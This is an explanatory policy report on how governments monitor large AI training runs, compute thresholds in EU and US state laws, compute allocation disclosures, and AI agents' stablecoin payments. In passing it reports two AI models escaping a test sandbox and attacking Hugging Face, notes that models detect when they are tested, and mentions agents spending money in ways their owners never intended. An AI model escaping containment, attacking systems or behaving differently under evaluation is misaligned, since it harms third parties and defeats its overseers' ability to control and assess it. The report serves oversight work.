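# Monitoring and reporting of large AI training runs and AI agents' payments

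## What would be monitored, and the basic terms

Proposals to monitor advanced AI cover the training of very large models and payments by AI agents, which are programs that can spend money with little or no human approval of each step. Monitoring of training would cover who trains the models, whose machines they use, and what else those machines do. Companies would report on both activities to a government, an auditor or the public. The European Union and California already require some reporting on large models. Rules for agents' payments are at an earlier stage and are based mostly on what banks already do.

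### Training runs and the machines behind them

The models in question are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the computer exposes the model to data and adjusts the parameters so that it learns. A training run is that process from start to usable model.

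Compute is the computing power that a run takes. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a run is its total FLOP, which is easy to confuse with speed, the number of operations per second. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In Heim and Koessler's example, that speed gives a total of about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations over a week. Rules about training runs are based on totals, while rules about chips and clusters of chips are usually based on speed.

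*What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), puts recent training runs by the leading companies at around 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everyone on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish one run. The figure is only a rough guide, because some leading models take less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations, and some a good deal less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家).

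An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of these operations side by side; most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. At the A100's full speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 100,000 chips a little over five weeks. Nvidia's later H100 is rated about three times as fast, but real training gets perhaps a third to a half of a chip's rated speed, so 100,000 H100s would need roughly three to five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1, a site that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. It drew about 140 megawatts, and Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought it online in 122 days.

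A site like that is a data center, a building or campus that houses the chips and supplies them with power and cooling. Two years on, Colossus 1 looks small next to the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average.

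Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. A company that rents out computing power is a compute provider, and the company that trains the model is the developer. According to Epoch AI's list of owners and users, Oracle owns a site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and three companies share Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus 1. Meta owns the data centers it uses, so it is both provider and developer.

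Besides training models, the chips run finished ones for customers, which engineers call inference. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites estimates that inference uses as much as 80 to 90 percent of AI computing power. Much of the rest goes to experiments, dead ends and models that companies never release. For the three developers that Ostrovsky charts (OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research compute, so a rule that covered only final runs would miss most of the research.

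### Agents, wallets and stablecoins

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including payments, with little or no human approval of each step. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that autonomy alone does not make an agent a financial matter. A simple script with authority over a wallet counts as one, but a customer-service bot does not, however autonomous it is, because it cannot create an obligation for anyone.

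Agents can pay through several systems, and many of the newer ones use stablecoins. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer designs to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. It exists on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. A wallet is the account that holds such tokens, and whoever has its secret key can move the money. Some people leave the key with a company, while in a self-hosted wallet the user holds it. In both cases the ledger shows a valid signature made with the key, but the signature alone does not reveal whether a person or a program made it.

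In Gong's example from finance, an agent that monitors a firm's collateral detects that the collateral's price has become volatile and looks for a faster price feed. It requests a quote from another agent, confirms that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is under its spending cap, pays in stablecoins, and attaches the receipt to its risk report. A person would have had to open an account with the seller or sign a contract first, which isn't worth doing for one small purchase.

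In Gong's account, the principal, the person or firm that gave the agent its task, stays legally responsible. But one bank account or wallet can serve several agents with different permissions, and one agent can work for several principals. The name on the account is therefore no longer enough, and an investigator also has to find out which agent acted, for whom, and under what instructions.

### The model banks already follow

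Most proposals for agents' payments, and several for compute, start from banks' existing duties. In the United States these date back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and other countries have close equivalents.

A bank must first establish who a customer is, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). It must keep records of accounts and transfers so that investigators can trace the money later, generally for five years in the United States. It must report large cash transactions, whatever their purpose; American regulators set the threshold at $10,000 in the 1970s. When a transaction appears to involve the proceeds of crime, or has no sensible explanation, the bank must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities and may not tell the customer.

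A report of a large transaction depends on a number, so a clerk or a computer can file it without exercising judgment, and a customer who knows the number can split a deposit to stay under it. A suspicion report depends on someone's judgment, which makes it harder to evade but less consistent, since banks that fear a penalty have a strong incentive to report too much. Both kinds of report have counterparts in AI. A compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, resembles the large-transaction rule and can be evaded in the same way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a customer whom one provider turns away could spread a job across several others.

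### What the monitoring is for

Supporters give four main reasons for monitoring, and each calls for different information.

The most common purpose of monitoring is early warning. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and some capabilities, such as automated hacking, could do great harm. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when there is no model yet to test. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. For that, a government needs to know the size of a run early and the test results later. The filter has become less reliable, though, because a model can now be at the frontier without an enormous run behind it. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute.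 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that the companies hold the best information on how far AI has begun to automate AI research, and that a sudden acceleration could catch governments unprepared. No figure for a single run would reveal how far that automation has gone.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and these export controls work only if officials can tell where the chips end up. According to Ansari, the controls depend on someone being able to verify the end user after a sale, detect chips that travel through third countries, and stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power from a cloud company. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Enforcement officers need to know where the chips are and who the customer really is, but can mostly ignore the size of any one training run.

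The third aim, to verify an agreement to slow AI development, became a practical question in late 2026, when senior figures at the leading companies began to discuss such an agreement in public. It is also the most demanding aim, because a company could cheat by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored machines. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that auditors need an account of all of a company's compute and what each part does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates such an account with two invented disclosures, in which research on new capabilities falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent under a slowdown.

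The parties could also limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. An auditor checking such a limit would need measurements from inside the laboratory, and a count of chips would be little help.

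Finally, tracing payments can serve two kinds of investigation that are easily confused. If a criminal uses an agent to move stolen money, the police want the name of the person behind the wallet. If an agent spends money in a way its owner never intended, the owner's name may already be known, and the useful evidence is the instruction the agent received, the limits on its authority and the log of its actions. A system that recorded only names would be nearly useless for this second kind of investigation.

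### Four questions for any reporting rule

The cash rule for banks specifies what triggers a report (a payment over the limit), who files it (the bank), who checks compliance (examiners, who review the bank's procedures and records), and who may read it (the treasury and law enforcement). All four questions are still in dispute for AI.

- What triggers a report? It could be a size, such as a training run above a threshold, or a date, such as a quarterly account of a company's compute. It could also be an event: a safety incident, or a payment that looks wrong.
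- Who files it? The developer knows most about a training run and also has the most reason to shade the figures. The compute provider already records chip-hours, hardware and network use for billing, as Ansari notes, but may not know what its customer is building. For a payment, the candidates include the agent's operator, the wallet company and the stablecoin issuer.
- How does anyone check it? Often nobody can. The European Union's AI Act, the American executive order of 2023 (since revoked) and Britain's voluntary scheme all relied on developers' own compute figures, Ansari found, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Outside audits are beginning, though with a different focus. Companies that signed a White House accord on AI have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on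 Thursday*, but that auditor's task is to monitor the safety of models.
- Who may see it? Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, American developers would publish their safety frameworks but send the government confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Fist and colleagues generally prefer publication, with an exception for especially sensitive details. Some companies volunteer figures: Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute.

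The answers affect one another. For example, a company will disclose more in a confidential report than in a public one, but outside experts cannot catch mistakes in a confidential report.

### How the two activities differ

There are few large training runs. By around the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. A government office could review even 306 models individually. The hardware is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

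Large runs are also hard to hide completely. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to find sites, and by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute. Analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images of the building and its cooling equipment, but they can't tell from the images whether the chips inside are training one model, running many small jobs or answering customers' questions.

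Agents' payments are small and potentially very numerous, as one may cover a single request for data or a single answer from a model. A bank would want identity checks and an account before dealing with an agent, but Gong points out that on public blockchains a program with a wallet can already use financial services without either. If one service blocks the wallet, its owner can create another wallet in moments or move to a different payment system. The transfers are often public, since anyone can read a public blockchain, but the ledger lists addresses rather than names.

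A regulator usually knows which companies to ask about large training runs, but has trouble finding out what happened inside the data center. When an agent pays on a public blockchain, the regulator can see the transfer but has trouble identifying the person behind it. Officials could also review every large training run in a year individually, but agents make too many payments for anyone to read a report on each one. Rules for payments therefore depend heavily on the companies that issue stablecoins, hold wallets and process transfers, and are weakest when a payment involves none of these companies.

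## Deciding which training runs must be reported

Most rules on large training runs define "large" by the total number of operations. A developer can calculate that total from either the model's design or the machines that train it.

### Counting the operations

From the model, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more. The formula omits some smaller calculations, such as comparing tokens across a very long document, so the true total is usually a little higher.

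From the hardware, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer uses 10,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40 percent utilization, the cluster does about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finishes the run in about 53 days.

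The run exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the developer must notify the European Commission if it plans to offer this model in the European Union. The run is far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's and New York's laws, which the same cluster would need about 293 days to reach.

A cloud company that rented out the chips could reach the same answer without seeing the model. It knows the number of chips and the number of days, so it has to estimate only the utilization. Utilization of 30 to 50 percent puts the run between 1.4 and 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if every chip had run at full speed in a faster 8-bit format, the total would have stayed below 10²⁶. Hardware records therefore give a firm upper limit on the size of a run, which helps check a developer's claim that it was too small to report.

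Small differences in counting can decide whether a law applies. Engineers often count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Counted that way, the example run comes to 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the European threshold. The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), avoided this problem by specifying that each such pair counts as two operations.

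Using the wrong parameter count can cause an even larger error. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula correctly uses only the active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Using all the parameters gives 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. A developer could make this mistake in good faith if a rule mentions only "parameters".

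### What the rules require

| Rule | Trigger | Report to government | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, 2024 (never final) | A run over 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of over 10²⁰ operations a second | Notice every quarter, with plans for the next six months | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ operations in total | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
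| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

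The Commerce Department's proposal came closest to a register of training runs. It grew out of President Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023. A company would have emailed notices to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security on four fixed dates a year. The notice due on April 15 would have listed everything planned up to October 15. The bureau would then have sent questions about the security of the training process, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the model had performed in tests by people trying to make it misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer. In each of the seven quarters after a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that.

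A cluster would have reached the proposed threshold with about 101,000 H100s on a fast network, measured by their 16-bit speed. In the month the department published the proposal, Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, almost exactly at the threshold.

The look-ahead mattered because a large cluster can finish a training run between quarterly notices. A company with 100,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in about a month. If it decided on April 20 to start such a run, its first notice would have been due on July 15, weeks after the run had ended. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the bureau asked the public whether quarterly notices were frequent enough, how it should store sensitive data, and whether the thresholds needed updating. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department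 never issued a final rule, so the proposed requirements never took effect.

That leaves the EU AI Act as the main law that requires developers to tell a government about a particular model because of its size. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The cluster in the example would pass 10²⁵ on about the thirtieth day, but a developer who planned a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ would know much earlier, so its notice should reach the Commission before training is far along. The duty began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can fine developers of these models.

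The American states took a different approach. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists four main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must send the state their assessments of those risks. All developers of frontier models must publish a short report with each new model and must report critical safety incidents. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model above the threshold, but it does not have to tell anyone that it has started. The law took effect in January 2026, although the National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later.

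New York and Illinois followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Registration gives officials a list of companies but not of training runs. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and does not list any requirement to notify officials when a run begins.

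There is no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill, and a separate draft by Anthropic was circulating in Congress by October 2026. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released new AI recommendations in November, he argued that the state was filling a gap left by Washington.

### A run, a framework and an incident

These duties produce different information. A notice of a run comes early but contains only a name, a size and a date. A framework describes how a company intends to handle risk in general. An incident report is specific, but it comes only after something has gone wrong, and only if the event fits the legal definition.

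In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials concluded the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in California's SB 53. Under the statute's definition, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack caused neither. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

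So the state had no right to a report on the attack or to notice of the training runs that produced the models. It learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

A defender of the law could reply that it was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the basis for them, and it gives public bodies some power to check. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues still want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they list which companies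 to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years.

The Hugging Face case is a problem for this defense, because the law is meant to gather evidence but missed one of the most informative events of its first year.

Newsom's recommendations would close part of the gap. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widen the range of incidents that companies must report (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). They have no legal force until the legislature acts (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Even then, faster incident reports would not provide early notice of a training run.

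### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler favor compute as a first filter for several reasons besides its link with capability. Compute is a single number that developers already track because it determines the cost of training. Outsiders can check it against hardware records, as in the example above. It is hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least with a given training method. And because large runs are expensive, the reporting burden falls on organizations that can afford to comply.

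*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, 2025) also recommends using compute only as a first filter.

A compute threshold used only as a filter can tolerate many false positives but few misses. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold spends a few hours on a form and perhaps some time on tests, whereas no official looks at a dangerous model that stays below it. The serious objections to compute thresholds are about misses.

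Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The California Legislature (2025) acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. At the time, supporters could still say that the leading models were above the threshold or soon would be.

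### Frontier models below the threshold

That defense became much weaker in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that some of them had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. An official who relied on those estimates would have believed that the threshold covered models that were actually below it.

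Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, so Anthropic has no duty to publish the report that must accompany a new frontier model. Anthropic publishes long accounts of its models' risks anyway, but a less forthcoming developer with equally efficient methods could legally choose not to. The law still applies to any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, which reduces the problem for today's large developers. It does not cover a new company that reaches the frontier without ever crossing the threshold.

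In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added this to an article on the model, in a note that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted. Anthropic also said that its future models would be much bigger, but nearly two years later most of its releases were still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

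One cause is that training methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that rate applied evenly across abilities, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to produce would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. The training run needed to produce it would fall below California's threshold almost at once and below Europe's within 16 months. Gains differ from task to task, so these dates are only illustrative, but a fixed threshold clearly goes out of date quickly.

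The other cause is that much of the improvement now comes after pretraining, the first stage of training. OpenAI's early models each used roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. But according to an Epoch AI estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Reinforcement learning after pretraining made up for the reduction.

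Kaplan compared pretraining loss with a capability score that combines results from many tests. Lower loss means better prediction, and a higher score means a more capable model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
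| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost identical pretraining loss, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining but scored below o1 and o3. A regulator who looked only at pretraining would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

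The main legal definitions include this later work. SB 53's total includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning. The Commerce Department would have counted any process by which a model learns from data. The AI Act's preamble also mentions synthetic data (text that one model generates to train another).

Training a model on its own output can take a lot of compute. Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model has it write 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then trains it on all of them. Writing takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six. Together they add 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which nearly doubles the compute used in the original run.

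Counting all training operations toward the threshold still leaves problems. Reinforcement learning can be split into many separate jobs over several months, on different machines, so a compute provider may never see anything that looks like one large run. A developer that keeps updating a model after release may pass the threshold during routine work, with no obvious moment to file a notice. The total is also a poor guide to a model's ability, because reinforcement learning and pretraining differ in how much they teach a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn between a thousandth and a millionth as much information from an hour of reinforcement learning as from an hour of pretraining.

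Compute still matters. Kaplan called it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But a developer can use it for experiments and developing better methods as well as for one big training run, and the thresholds measure only the size of that run.

### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ would catch many models that 10²⁶ misses. Europe already uses it, and so does the Anthropic draft in Congress, which has met strong opposition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the cost of compliance could favor the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes,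 *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

Kaplan's article, published four days later, weakens the second point. If many frontier models use less than 10²⁶, then 10²⁵ is much nearer the frontier than Sacks supposed. His worry about startups is better founded. On H100s at 40 percent utilization, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that is $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The price will fall as chips improve, and Kumar and Manning's forecast of many more models above 10²⁵ also supports his worry.

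Better algorithms let developers train capable models below a fixed reporting threshold, while cheaper chips bring ordinary models above it. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the capable models, but developers would also have to report more ordinary ones.

False positives matter more when the law requires more of developers. A one-page notice is a trivial cost beside a $14 million run, but an annual audit is a significant one. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a low threshold for audits and safety frameworks, but weak against a low threshold for notice alone. The revoked executive order set a lower reporting threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, where a small model might do unusual harm.

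Someone also has to keep the threshold current. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new act of parliament. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether the state's definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them. Because training efficiency improves several times over in a year, definitions that are updated through an annual report and then a bill may always be out of date.

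### Triggers based on the company

A law can also apply to a company as a whole, regardless of the size of its individual runs. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do this in part through their $500 million revenue thresholds, but these only narrow the group of companies already covered because of the compute they use, so a company whose models all fall below 10²⁶ operations is not covered, however high its revenue. California legislators raised the revenue figure and dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

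Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), would go further and make the company's spending on AI research and development the main trigger. A developer couldn't avoid the duties by splitting a run or training more efficiently, and accountants already examine spending. The duties would also cover unreleased models and risky experiments, which matters after an attack by models still under test.

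Revenue alone would be a poor measure, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and sell nothing. Spending on AI research would be better, though companies would argue about which engineers and chips count, a problem that also affects compute allocation disclosures. Neither measure would have much effect on a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply. With either one, officials would know which companies to watch but would still need a separate notice to learn that a new model was coming.

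The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, combined cost and compute in its test for individual models. It would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the model used a certain amount of compute and cost more than $10 million at market prices. The cost test would have protected small developers as chips got cheaper, but it would also have exempted efficient developers, a weakness that Kaplan's figures also show in the compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 also placed duties on compute providers, who could have been an independent source for the numbers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

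### Triggers based on what a model can do

The most direct approach is to regulate models for their abilities. The Commerce Department's proposal included a definition based on abilities, which covered, for example, models that could deceive the people who oversee them, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The AI Act already combines this approach with a compute threshold. The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its abilities or number of users justify it. That power is a sensible way to cover frontier models that fall below the threshold, provided that the Commission finds out they exist.

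Capability tests also have problems. Developers can't test a model before training it, so a reporting rule based on test scores can't give advance warning of a training run. A developer that wants a low score may put little effort into testing. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test harder to interpret. And once scores have legal consequences, companies have a reason to train their models to avoid the scores that trigger them.

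OpenAI has suggested basing the reporting requirement on pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. An employee of the testing group METR, who posts as Tenobrus, considers loss a better basis than compute because so much of the recent acceleration has come from efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and largely agrees, but adds that loss figures are hard to compare between companies because each uses its own data and way of splitting text into tokens. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore first need a common test.

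Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. He also wants companies to track how much AI is speeding up their own research. California's panel went further and recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development.

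## Reporting what a company's computing power is used for

A company can do much of the work on its next model before training starts. Its researchers run many smaller experiments to find better algorithms and data, and AI agents now do a growing share of that work. By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the AI research and development that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

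A register of large training runs could entirely miss a speedup in AI progress that comes from AI agents doing research. Agents that write code or analyze results use inference, which normally doesn't count toward the size of any training run. METR reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own research probably explained most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors).

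Some researchers therefore want companies to account for all their compute. A compute allocation disclosure is a periodic report of how a company divides its compute among uses such as research and serving customers. The idea gained support in late 2026 during a debate about "pacing", which Lifland defines as delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing on September 12, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight.

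ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats limits on research inputs, such as compute, as the most representative kind of pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested in August that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their compute for inference. Neither limit can be enforced unless someone knows what the companies' chips are being used for.

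### From a log of jobs to a public report

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published the most detailed method so far. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry includes the chip-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. For a research job, the company adds the code and datasets. For inference, it adds the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output will be used for training. In Dean and Larsen's mock-up, one research job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, and its entry lists a training script and a dataset.

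Entries also link to one another. If an AI agent starts an experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment refer to each other. An auditor can then trace a piece of automated research from the first request to the last job, even if no person ordered the steps in between.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The result depends on whether it compares the chips' arithmetic speed or memory speed. An A100 does arithmetic at about 32 percent of an H100's speed, but the 80-gigabyte version reads its memory at about 61 percent of an H100's speed. Suppose a company spends 100,000 H100-hours on research and 100,000 A100-hours on serving customers. Research accounts for 76 percent of the total if the company compares arithmetic speed, and 62 percent if it compares memory speed. Either choice is defensible, because training depends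 heavily on arithmetic while serving customers often depends more on memory. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios, which would at least let readers compare two companies' reports on the same basis.

The company then sorts the jobs, mainly by whether they help make models more capable. It uses AI for some of the classification and people for the rest. Dean and Larsen's "capabilities" category includes experimenting on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities.

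The company also estimates how much compute is idle. This includes spare chips kept to replace failed ones, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. Idle compute needs its own line because the shares should add up to all the compute the company has.

Dean and Larsen's two invented disclosures show the result for one company, first at full speed and then under a slowdown.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowdown |
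|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Compute used to serve customers also counts toward capabilities when the company later trains on the output, because it has then produced training data. This is why the capabilities total is 66 percent at full speed and 20 percent under the slowdown.

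The company would publish such a breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks. It would also explain its method, estimate its error rate, and list any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. A project that takes 10 percent of the non-capabilities compute has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 independent draws. For a project that takes 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent in one report but more than 99 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. Outside experts could therefore read about nearly every large project that the company had classified as non-capabilities work.

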